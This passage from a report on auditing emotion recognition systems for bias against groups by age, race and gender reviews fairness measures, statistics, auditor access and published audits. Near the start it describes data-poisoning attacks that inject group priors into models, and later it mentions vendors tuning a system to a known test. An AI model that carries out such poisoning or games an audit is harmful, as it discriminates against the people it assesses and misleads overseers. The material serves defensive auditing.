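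The face model received only images, with no data on age or race, yet the corruption affected particular age and race groups. Jagielski and colleagues infer that the model had learned to distinguish these groups by itself. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a group prior just because a vendor says its system never collects data on ethnicity.

More recently, researchers have tried to widen the gap between groups directly. Chan and Tong tested their attack on data about credit risk, drug use and reoffending, with four types of model for each. Their main measure was the larger of the differences between men and women in recall and in false positive rate. In 4 of the 12 combinations it reached 1, its highest possible value, which means that for at least one true label, the model gave the positive answer to everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

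This result is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any acceptance test would catch so large a loss of accuracy. The attackers added as many examples as the original dataset contained, and the model's accuracy fell by between 18 and 42 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues did less damage overall and would be harder to notice.

Neither study used emotion labels. Lower accuracy for a group also differs from a prior towards a particular emotion, since the errors could favour any label. Combined with the experiments on FER+ and AffectNet, though, these results leave little doubt that someone with enough control over the training data could inject a group prior into an emotion recognition system.

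### Describing a group in the prompt

A system built on a general language model can acquire a group prior without any training, because its instructions may describe the people it will assess. If the instructions raised the model's prior for anger from 5% to 20%, the prior odds would rise from 0.053 to 0.25. Evidence favoring anger 10 to 1 would then give a 71% probability of anger instead of 34%.

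A single word can also skew how people judge emotions. Herbert and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which observers judging identical emotional responses from infants tended to describe them as anger if the infant was labelled a boy and as fear if it was labelled a girl.

Herbert and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models. They took 1,000 written captions of photographs, each describing a person and a setting, and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. Each model then chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26, and the researchers compared how often it chose each emotion for men and for women. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini showed one for doubt or confusion, Mistral for pleasure, and Llama for anticipation and sensitivity. No model showed a significant difference for anger.

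The paper concludes that most of the models are biased for at least one emotion, but its own figures show this for three of the six. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about 8 at the 5% level if the comparisons were independent. However, the test compares totals, so it would miss changes in a model's answers to individual captions that cancelled out. Swapping the gender in a short caption seems to have had little overall effect on these models.

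Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Mistral, one on 200 captions about women and the other on 200 captions about men. They gave both copies the same 1,000 captions with all mention of gender removed. The copy trained on captions about women reported suffering 79 times and fatigue 71 times, against 20 and 24 for the other copy. The copy trained on captions about men reported fear 59 times and disquiet 188 times, against 23 and 76. Anger hardly differed, at 20 and 17.

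Because the captions no longer mentioned gender, these are priors that each copy applied to everyone. The experiment also does not prove that gender was the cause, since any two samples of 200 captions will differ in other ways, and the researchers did not compare two samples about the same gender. It does suggest that a few hundred examples can noticeably change which emotions a model tends to report.

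Other studies changed the persona, or identity, that a language model adopts and found larger effects. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, used 2,700 short scenarios, 20 for each of 135 emotion words. They asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion as a member of a particular group would, such as an Asian person or a person with a physical disability.

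With an Asian persona, the model often answered "shame" for scenarios written to convey anger, fear or sadness. With a Hindu persona, it often chose "guilt". With the persona of a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of scenarios, although the researchers had written fewer than 1% to convey that emotion. With Black personas, it often labeled sadness as anger. When the researchers grouped the words into six broad emotions, about 76% of the scenarios the model labeled as anger with low-income Black personas had been written to convey anger, compared with about 81% with low-income White personas. With low-income female personas, the model chose fear too often, and fewer than half of the scenarios it labeled as fear had been written to convey it.

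*From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 110 nationalities and four language models. It used people's accounts of emotional events and told each model to adopt the identity of a person from a given country. The emotions the models attributed differed significantly by nationality, in ways the study describes as overgeneralised cultural norms.

These personas describe the observer, but an emotion recognition system would more often be given a description of the person it observes. A model that answers "frustration" when it speaks as a disabled person might well do the same when it judges one, but neither study tested this. The persona results could also reflect real differences between readers. Okawa and colleagues asked 60 people to label one scenario for each word, and found that Black participants, like the Black personas, were more likely than others to read fear as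 anger. Women and female personas both tended to read anger as fear. The patterns were stronger in people than in the model, but only 16 participants were Black, so the comparison is rough.

The caption results and the persona results may differ partly because of wording. A caption that mentions a woman gives the model an incidental detail, while an instruction to answer as a member of a group makes the group central to the task. A prompt stating that certain travellers tend to be hostile would be more explicit than either. An auditor should therefore ask for the complete prompt, including any text the system adds automatically about a person's name, nationality or location.

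### Cases outside the laboratory

There seems to be no documented case of someone deliberately injecting a group prior into a deployed emotion recognition system. The known examples of deliberate injection are experiments, and the skews in public datasets look accidental.

This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders rarely see a vendor's training data, prompts or thresholds. Tampering may also be unnecessary. An operator who wants a system that reads men as angrier than women can probably get one by training on an unmodified public dataset, and could then truthfully say that nobody had altered the data.

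## Measuring errors group by group

The experiments with skewed data suggest that a system trained on a dataset like AffectNet will recognise anger better in men than in women. The size of the gap in a particular product depends on the model, the threshold and the people the system screens, so an auditor has to test the finished system to measure it. Georgiou and colleagues consider fairness evaluation and reporting underdeveloped in facial expression research, so the vendor may not have run such a test.

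### Choosing a measure

Four measures cover most of what an auditor needs. The table describes them for the label "angry", but the auditor should calculate them for every label, because an average over seven emotions can hide a large gap between groups in one of them.

| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Harm if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Recall gap | The share of angry people whom the system labels "angry" | The system misses more cases in one group |
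| False positive gap | The share of people who are not angry whom the system labels "angry" | One group faces more unwarranted suspicion, questioning or rejection |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people whom the system labels "angry" | One group attracts more attention, whether or not the labels are right |
| Calibration | The share of people with a given score who really are angry | Staff trust a score more than it deserves for one group |

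If the system scores people on scales such as valence, the auditor can compare groups by how far these scores are above or below the raters' scores.

The false positive gap usually matters most when a system singles people out. Few people in a queue or on a phone line are angry, so nearly everyone the system screens could be wrongly labelled angry, and only a few could be missed. A false label also harms the person who receives it, who may never learn of it, whereas an angry caller the system misses loses at most a call from a supervisor. Recall matters more in uses such as pain recognition or crisis lines.

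Demographic parity is useful when the labels used as ground truth are suspect. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two prediction models and chose demographic parity for the one that predicted reoffending, because police re-arrest records carry a history of racial bias. Emotion labels have a similar problem if annotators see anger more readily in some groups' faces. However, a difference in rates is not an error if the groups really differ. A system could also satisfy demographic parity by flagging the angriest 10% of one group and a random 10% of the other.

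For their other model, which predicted health insurance coverage, Zaccour and colleagues used the average odds difference, the mean of the recall gap and the false positive gap. An auditor should also look at the two gaps separately, because they can cancel out. If recall is 10 points lower for a group and the false positive rate is 10 points higher, the average is zero, even though the system serves that group worse on both measures. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) criticizes evaluations because they tend to use only a few measures and assume that these agree, and proposes an index of how much the measures disagree about the same face recognition model.

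The threshold also affects the result. Face recognition, which checks identity rather than emotion, has an international standard for comparing groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the standard recommends applying one threshold to everyone, because choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds that the standard calls for both differences and ratios between groups and prescribes no single fairness score. Both measures are informative because false positive rates of 6% and 10% have the same ratio as rates of 0.6% and 1%, but the first pair produces ten times as many extra false alarms.

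An auditor of an emotion recognition system can test the model the same way, and should then repeat the test at the threshold each site uses.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 travellers in one group are angry, and 50 of the 1,000 in another. A system has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 6% in both groups. In the first group, it flags 140 angry people and 48 others as angry, so 74% of those flagged are angry. In the second, it flags 35 angry people and 57 others, so 38% are. The error rates are equal, but a flag is about twice as likely to be correct in the first group. The system also flags 18.8% of the first group and 9.2% of the second, which violates demographic parity.

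The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be the share of a group who are angry and q the share of flagged people who are angry. Dividing the number of correct flags by the number of false ones gives q / (1 − q), and rearranging that gives

false positive rate = recall × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

If two groups have the same recall and q but different p, their false positive rates must differ. With equal recall, the label would be as trustworthy in the second group as in the first only if the second group's false positive rate fell to 1.3%. Calm people in the first group would then be almost five times as likely to be wrongly flagged as calm people in the second.

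*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version of this result for scores. When groups have different base rates (shares of people with the condition), calibrated scores cannot also have the same average across groups for both truly positive and truly negative people. Demographic parity conflicts with calibration, and also with having both averages equal. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, and says that otherwise the people responsible face a difficult choice between the measures.

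*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One argument for this view is that a group with more borderline cases will have more false positives even if every score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold. This argument is weaker for emotion recognition than for areas such as loan defaults, because developers seldom know how often each group is angry. A vendor who attributes a gap to base rates should therefore have evidence of those rates from the setting where the system will run. If the groups there are about equally angry, all four measures can be equal, so the gap is not mathematically unavoidable.

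### Finding enough test cases

The best test data come from the place where the system will run, with emotion labels checked as carefully as the training labels. Vendors more often offer results on public test sets, which can include very few people from some groups. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) found that AffectNet's test set of about 4,000 images included only 27 of people aged 70 or older, or roughly three for each of its eight labels. The test set of GFT, a collection of recordings of small groups talking, had no Asian people.

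The researchers divided the datasets again so that each part had a similar mix of emotions, ages, races and genders. AffectNet's new test set has 87,710 images, of which 1,061 show people aged 70 or older. Some methods that outperformed others on the old split no longer did on the new one. An auditor can't simply adopt the new test set, because more than 83,000 of its images must come from the old training set. A product trained on AffectNet was probably trained on those images, so its results on them would be misleadingly good.

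Counting images can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) combined several datasets of facial movements into more than a million video frames, but these showed only 526 people. A peak in the data at age 19 came mainly from one long video of one young woman. A thousand frames of her are little evidence about other women her age, so the auditor should count people, or use a statistical method that accounts for repeated images of the same person.

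### Deciding who belongs to which group

An auditor can ask people which group they belong to, ask observers to judge from appearance, or use a classifier to predict the group. Each method has its own errors.

Self-reports are the only way to know how people describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a test collection of images of people who gave consent and described themselves. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, it has more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas. Participants could select several regions of ancestry, which is more accurate than forcing one choice but means that groups overlap. Nature Asia reports that the collection was challenging and expensive to create. FHIBE is a general benchmark for computer vision, so an auditor of emotion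 recognition would probably have to add expression labels. Some people may also decline to describe themselves, and they may differ from those who answer.

A face model responds to appearance, however, which can differ from a self-report. In *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, Lian and Celiktutan (2025) defend labels based on perception for this reason, and because self-reports are hard to collect on a large scale.

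Observers do not always agree about appearance. Pahl and colleagues had four people judge the gender, age and ethnicity of the subjects in their datasets, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.99 for gender, 0.85 for age and 0.75 for ethnicity. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as good and 0.667 as enough for tentative conclusions. In a small collection of children's faces, agreement on ethnicity fell to 0.36, perhaps because the observers found it hard to tell Hispanic from Euro-American children. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since observers can share a wrong impression.

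Labelling groups with a classifier takes little work, and FairFace is the usual choice. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 photographs balanced across seven race groups and accepted a label if at least two of three crowd workers agreed on it. A classifier trained on these photographs therefore predicts how crowd workers would label a face. On photographs from other sources, it was more accurate than classifiers trained on earlier datasets, and its accuracy varied less between racial groups. Wei and colleagues checked FairFace on generated faces. Its recall for gender stayed between 97% and 100% across six emotions, which is reassuring for an audit of emotion labels. It confused Asian and White faces in at most 2% of cases, but its recall for White faces was only 70% to 80%, and it sometimes put people in the age band next to the right one. Generated faces may be easier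 to classify than real ones, though, and *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes that gender classifiers have been less accurate for women and for people with dark skin.

Random errors in guessing people's group tend to make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 9,000 calm people belong to a majority with a false positive rate of 6%, and 1,000 belong to a minority with a rate of 10%. A classifier that guesses group membership wrongly puts a random 20% of each group in the other. The people it labels as minority are then 800 minority members and 1,800 majority members, with a combined false positive rate of 7.2%. The rate for those it labels as majority is 6.1%, so the measured gap is 1.1 points instead of 4.

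Errors that depend on the expression can also create a gap. If a classifier mistakes scowling women for men, their false "angry" labels count towards the men's rate. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports a similar problem in regression audits that use guessed race, where the estimated disparities mix the effects on several groups. The paper recommends treating such tests as diagnostic, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

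Lian and Celiktutan tested how much this matters for facial expressions. They measured a model's recall on AffectNet using group labels guessed by two classifiers, and compared the results with those from existing demographic annotations. For each of seven expressions, they checked whether the guessed labels identified the correct group as having the highest recall.

| Characteristic | Expressions with the wrong best-served group, classifier trained on FairFace | Same, classifier trained on UTKFace |
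|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Race | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Age | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The annotations they treated as correct seem to come from the same project as *Bridging the Gap*, in which two people labelled about 20,000 images from each image dataset and a model labelled the rest, so some of those annotations were probably guesses too. Guessed gender still looks good enough for a first test, but guessed race and age do not. An auditor who has to use guessed race or age should have people label a sample and report how often the classifier was wrong in each group.

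### Combinations of age, gender and race

Checking gender and race separately can miss a problem that affects a combination of the two. If the false positive rate is 10% for Black men and White women and 6% for White men and Black women, and the four groups are the same size, the rate is 8% for men, for women, for Black people and for White people.

*DSAP* (2023), a method for comparing the demographic make-up of datasets, treats every combination of characteristics as a separate group. FairFace's nine age bands, two genders and seven races give 126 groups, or 882 cells when each group is split by seven emotions. Even AffectNet's enlarged test set would average only about 100 images per cell, and many cells would be nearly empty. Choosing a few combinations before the test is more practical, based on who will be on camera and which stereotypes are likely to harm them. At an airport, these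 might include young Middle Eastern men and Black men, with "angry" as the label to test.

### Matched pairs

A gap in error rates does not prove that a model responds to the group. For example, the angry women in the test set may have scowled less than the angry men. To tell which is the cause, the auditor can use *matched pairs*, which show the same expression on two faces that differ only in apparent group. If the label changes within a pair, the change must be due to the face and not the expression. Herbert and colleagues applied the same idea to text by swapping the gender in captions.

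In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) used unusually well-controlled pairs of clips to test software that names the actions in a video. They rendered ten clips of each of 20 actions in a simulator and gave the figure seven different skin textures, keeping the motion, clothing, camera and background identical. In one case, a model correctly labelled a cartwheel by a lighter-skinned figure but labelled the same movement by a darker-skinned figure "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. The most accurate of the three models they tested for bias also changed its labels most often when the skin tone changed. They excluded two other models that did little better than chance on simulated video, because changes in those models' labels would have meant little.

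They chose simulation because generative AI can introduce visual artefacts, and human actors never repeat a movement exactly. The problem is more serious for faces, because features that indicate a group can also affect the expression. Software that makes a face look older may add furrows and lower the brows, which can look like a frown. Software that makes it look more masculine may thicken the eyebrows. Raising the pitch of a man's voice to make it sound like a woman's also changes one of the main signs of excitement. The auditor would then unknowingly be comparing two different expressions.

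Trained coders can check whether both faces in a pair show the same muscle movements, and the auditor can discard pairs that don't match. Changing only the skin tone is safer because it doesn't change the shape of the face, but skin tone is only part of what people perceive as race.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a system labels only one of the two faces "angry" in 40 of 500 pairs, and in 30 of those it is the darker face. If skin tone had no systematic effect, we would expect a split of about 20 to 20, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests (McNemar's test). A split of 20 to 20 would show that the system is unstable, but not that it favours either group.

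Matched pairs can't replace error rates. A system that treats both halves of every pair the same can still wrongly flag one group more often if people in that group scowl more when they are calm.

### Ruling out chance

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people from each of two groups, none of them angry, and the system labels 6% of one group and 10% of the other "angry". The gap is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

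√[(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) + (0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000)] = 0.012, or 1.2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from 1.6 to 6.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although the true gap could be fairly small.

With 100 people per group and the same rates, the interval runs from −3.5 to 11.5 points, so the result is compatible with no gap, a gap in the opposite direction or one almost three times as large as the estimate. A vendor who reports "no significant difference" from such a test has shown only that the test was too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 6% and 10%, an auditor needs about 720 calm people per group. Detecting a gap between 6% and 7% takes about 9,500 per group.

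In the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, estimates became much less reliable below about 1,000 cases. For one model with a true gap of 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25% of samples of 500, so the result of a small audit can be wrong about which group a system harms.

The auditor should convert a 4-point gap in false alarm rates into numbers of people, because it can sound minor. Suppose the system screens 10,000 people from each group and 1% of them are truly angry. It would raise 594 false alarms among the other 9,900 people in one group and 990 in the other. Even if the system caught all 100 angry people in each group, only 14% of its alarms would be correct in the first group and 9% in the second.

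When angry people are this rare, the same screenings provide little evidence about recall. A sample of 1,000 people would include about ten who are angry, so the auditor has to find more of them elsewhere. Even with 100 angry people, the estimate is imprecise. If the system recognises 70 of them, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 61% to 79%.

Testing many groups and emotions makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a gap where none exists, so an auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a fair system has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap then counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. For the gap between 6% and 10%, with 1,000 people per group, that probability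 is about 0.1%, so the gap would remain significant with up to about 50 tests.

The Bonferroni correction can change an audit's conclusions. Băltărețu and colleagues compared every pair of skin tones and at first found several significant differences in how often labels changed, but nearly all lost significance after the correction. They note that the models may not be biased against particular skin tones, or that their videos may have been too unrealistic to reveal such a bias. The correction also makes real gaps easier to miss. A good compromise is to choose the few most important comparisons in advance, correct only for those, and treat any other large gap as a reason to collect new data.

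### A framework that compares a model's internal features

Lian and Celiktutan note that many studies of bias in facial expression recognition report gaps between groups without any significance test, citing five examples. They use a permutation test to address this. For each expression, they find the group with the highest recall and calculate the gap between it and another group. They then shuffle the group labels of the images 10,000 times and recalculate the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the original, they keep the original gap. Otherwise, they record it as zero.

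On AffectNet, the largest recall gaps to pass this test were about 9 points for gender, 17 for race and 34 for age. The test covers 56 gaps for one model, each at the 5% level, so about three could pass by chance alone. Choosing the best-served group after seeing the results raises that number. The researchers also warn that a recorded zero means only that the evidence for a gap was insufficient.

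The larger part of their framework is for test faces that have no group labels. It uses a second collection of faces already labelled by apparent group, such as FairFace. The auditor runs both collections through the model and extracts the features, the numbers that represent each face just before the model outputs a label. The method then calculates how similar the features of the angry test faces are, on average, to those of the men and, separately, the women in the second collection. If the angry faces are closer to the men, the model probably associates anger with men.

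This method correctly identified the best-served group for every expression and all three characteristics, while guessed labels often failed on race and age. Its values also differed from the recall gaps by less than one percentage point. That is surprisingly close, because nothing in the definitions makes a difference in similarity equal a difference in recall. Other researchers should repeat the result before an auditor uses the method to estimate the size of a gap. It is more plausible as a way to find where gaps may exist. It does not measure false positives, so an auditor concerned about calm people labelled "angry" still needs a labelled test set.

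### What different levels of access allow

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table applies these levels to emotion recognition and adds the case in which the auditor receives only totals.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Totals of correct and wrong labels for each group | Calculate recall, false positive rates and demographic parity, but not check the true labels |
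| Queries only (black box) | Run an independent test set and matched pairs |
| Queries that also return scores (a form of grey box) | Check calibration and the effect of other thresholds |
| The model's weights and internal features (white box) | Compare internal features and examine whether the model represents apparent groups |
| Training data, documentation and deployment details (outside the box) | Trace a gap to its source and check whether the model has seen the test images |

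Totals can be enough to show discrimination. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to investigate a fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowances in 2021. The tables later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. In the researchers' simulations, adding random noise to the tables to protect individuals rarely misled the auditor unless the noise was heavy or the sample small. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for an operator to refuse to share totals. An auditor who has data but can't query the model has to build a copy and test that, which in their reoffending example required about 2.6 times as much data for similar reliability.

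*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because querying produces evidence about the actual product. With query access alone, an auditor can show that a system wrongly labels one group "angry" more often on a given test set, and that changing only the apparent group changes its answers. These findings are enough to challenge a vendor's claim of equal performance.

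Queries alone do not reveal whether the gap comes from the images, the annotators, the pretrained weights or a hidden prompt. They also cannot prove that a system is fair, since it may fail on inputs that nobody tried. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test can correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem, so the auditor should keep the test set secret.

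The system the auditor queries must also match the one in use, including any text the live system adds to the prompt. The contract should therefore give the auditor the live configuration, including its prompt and thresholds, and require the vendor to report any later change to the model.

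## What published audits have found

Outside researchers have run some of these tests on real systems, usually by sending inputs to a commercial service or by downloading an open model. Auditors can use the results to decide which gaps to look for first. But the audits use different measures, and several describe products that have since changed, so a published figure can't replace testing the product in question.

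### Race and negative labels on faces

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared the emotion scores that two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. The portraits suit this comparison because the players are all men of similar age and build, wear similar clothes and look into the camera. Both services gave Black players more negative scores on average. In *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, an article in The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces, and that Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

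Face++ scored the smiles of basketball players Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost the same, at 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's service rated both men above 90% happy, but gave Collison a small contempt score and Hayward none.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's gap between the groups appeared when an expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. A group prior would produce Microsoft's pattern, because a prior has the most influence when the evidence is weak. Face++ may have had a stronger prior, or its anger score may have depended on parts of the face that don't affect its smile score, such as the brows.

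The second possibility points to a weakness in the study. Equal smile scores do not guarantee equal expressions, and the scores in the Collison example came from Face++ itself. Rhue also compared the services' scores with each other rather than with true labels, so the study gives no recall or false positive rate. The ratios are weak evidence of how often either service would have labelled a player "angry", since an average score of 4% is twice 2% but both are far below any sensible threshold. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion labels from its Face API, so the study's Microsoft results are now historical.

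Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined open models and their training data. They sampled about 380 images from each of two datasets, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and judged which expressions were posed. A smile counted as posed if the lips moved but the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions they looked for clues such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a subject looking straight at the camera under bright artificial light. By these criteria, 47% of the AffectNet sample and 35% of the RAF-DB sample were posed, although researchers built both datasets to capture natural expressions.

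The clues are rough. The percentages also do not describe the full datasets, in which happy faces dominate, because Khan and Stinson sampled every emotion label equally. Even so, a high score on either dataset probably overstates how well a product will work on people who are not posing, because models do better on posed expressions than on spontaneous ones.

Khan and Stinson then ran two models, one trained on each dataset, on faces from FairFace. For each apparent racial group, they collected 361 to 401 faces that a model had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, disgust or contempt). They looked at each face and recorded whether it was smiling or neutral.

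| Apparent group | Smiling, among faces with a negative label | Neutral, among faces with a negative label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Adding the columns shows that about 44% of the White faces with a negative label had neither a smile nor a neutral expression, compared with 16% of the Black faces and 11% of the Indian faces. In the neutral column, every group's difference from White faces was statistically significant. In the smiling column, the difference was not significant for Latino faces or for Middle Eastern faces, which the table omits. The samples are small, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. For smiling faces, the 95% interval for the gap between Black and White faces runs from about 3 to 16 percentage points.

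A bigger problem is that these figures measure the share of negatively labelled faces that were smiling, not the share of smiling faces that were labelled negative, which is the false positive rate. They therefore depend on how many people in each group smile. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 2% of smiling faces and 30% of other faces, whatever the group. If half of one group is smiling, smiling faces make up 6% of its negative labels. If 70% of another group is smiling, they make up 13%. This measure would show a twofold gap even though the model treats the two groups identically. FairFace consists mostly of smiling faces, and Khan and Stinson do not compare how often each group smiles.

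The auditors also labelled the smiles themselves, counting only smiles with parted lips, so they may have missed closed-mouth smiles. They could not test whether the original annotators were biased against people with dark skin, because only 4% of the sampled training images showed people with the darkest skin tones. Their audit is good evidence that open models often give negative labels to smiling and neutral faces, and reasonable evidence that this happens more to people who do not look White.

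### Older faces

The evidence of a gap is stronger for age. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft and Sighthound in 2019 and 2020 on FACES, a database in which 171 adults pose six expressions under identical studio conditions. The adults are aged 19 to 31, 39 to 55, or 69 to 80. All four services were most accurate on the youngest group and least accurate on the oldest, where none did better than 68%. The researchers found that gender did not explain the gap.

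Human judges had reportedly identified the expressions in the photographs with at least 95% accuracy, which would suggest that the fault lay entirely with the software. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) used ratings of the same photographs by 154 people, who chose the intended expression 85% of the time for young faces and 76% for older ones, so older faces are harder for people too. Older raters had no advantage with faces of their own age.

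Wang then tested five open models, two trained on AffectNet and three on RAF-DB, on all 2,052 photographs. Their accuracy was 11.7 to 15.2 points lower on older faces than on young ones, and model size and design made little difference. Changes in lighting, cropping and the intensity of the expression did not account for the gap either. The table gives the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points, for each expression. It omits "surprise" because the human raters did not have that option.

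| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The AffectNet models labelled 62% of neutral older faces as sad or angry (about 32% sad and 30% angry). They were also slightly better at recognising anger in older faces than in young ones. We would expect this from models that lean towards labelling older faces angry, so it isn't good evidence that they work better for older people.

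The models trained on RAF-DB failed differently, by missing fear, disgust and anger. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference. These models were also very sensitive to how closely Wang cropped the photographs. A looser crop lowered their accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 points, more than any difference in age did. Auditors should therefore run images through the product's own software instead of preparing them separately.

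Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, trained three other networks on AffectNet and found the largest disparities for older people in neutral, sad and angry faces. This supports Wang's finding, but not independently, because the older test faces also came from FACES. They looked for other suitable collections and found none with enough older people. All three audits therefore used posed studio photographs of the same 57 older adults. The direction of the gap is well established for photographs of this kind, but nobody has shown how large it is for older people going about their day.

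Two tests found little or no gap. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) describes a test of FaceReader, a commercial product from the Dutch company Noldus, on faces from an image generator. The software agreed well with human judges for every age group except children, according to Gaya-Morey and colleagues. But the test used only 80 images, about 20 for each of four age groups, so it could have missed any gap that wasn't very large.

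The organisers of the *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a competition for expression recognition software, reported no bias by age or gender. One team's emotion recognition accuracy was 93.8% for people under 20, 94.3% for those aged 20 to 39 and 94.1% for those aged 40 or over. These figures are weak evidence about accuracy for old people, because the last group put people of 40 with people of 80, and an algorithm had estimated everyone's age. Another team's accuracy in recognising muscle movements was 77.9% for the youngest group and 84.3% for the oldest. The organisers found no statistically significant differences, but the 6-point gap against children and teenagers deserved a closer look.

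### Visible teeth as a shortcut

Nobody trained general vision-language models specifically to recognise emotions, so it is hard to know which facial features they use. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines one candidate, visible teeth. An annotator marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of seven emotions. The researchers then asked ten vision-language models, and one model trained only on facial expressions, to name the emotion.

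Teeth were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces, but in only 112 of the neutral ones and 196 of the angry ones. A model can therefore do fairly well by treating teeth as a sign of happiness. Nearly all the models did worse when the teeth were hidden. Average recall over the seven emotions fell from 56% to 45% for the best model and from 46% to 39% for the specialised one. The paper calls the best model GPT-4o, but its results table lists the smaller GPT-4o mini.

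When the GPT model reported teeth that were not there, it labelled most of the faces happy, including every face whose true label was surprise. This shortcut works well for happy faces but badly for others. The model's average recall fell to 33%, but its overall accuracy was 61%, higher than the 50% it reached when it correctly reported no teeth, probably because many of the faces were closed-mouth smiles, which it labelled correctly.

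The researchers also asked the model to describe each face and rate how pleasant its emotion was. The model's descriptions of features such as brows and lips accounted for 72% of the variation in its pleasantness ratings, and raised eyebrows had the strongest positive effect. This shows that its answers are consistent with one another, but it does not prove that the model used those features, because a model can describe a face in a way that fits a rating it reached by other means.

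*Reading Smiles* did not compare demographic groups, so its relevance to bias is a plausible inference. People differ in how much of their teeth they show when they smile, and some hide them because of missing or damaged teeth or local manners. A system that relies on teeth will find less happiness in any group that shows them less. An auditor can test for this by comparing open-mouth and closed-mouth smiles within each group. Any gap in this test would have a known mechanism, unlike the gaps between groups that Hosseini and colleagues found in vision transformers.

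### Dialect and gender in text

The strongest audit of a text system, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), concerns African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own regular grammar. In "She a nurse", for example, the verb "is" drops out by rule. The researchers wrote software that scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles for features of this kind, then sampled 875 of them. About half of the sample had many such features. The other half had few or none, and the researchers treated these tweets as General American English.

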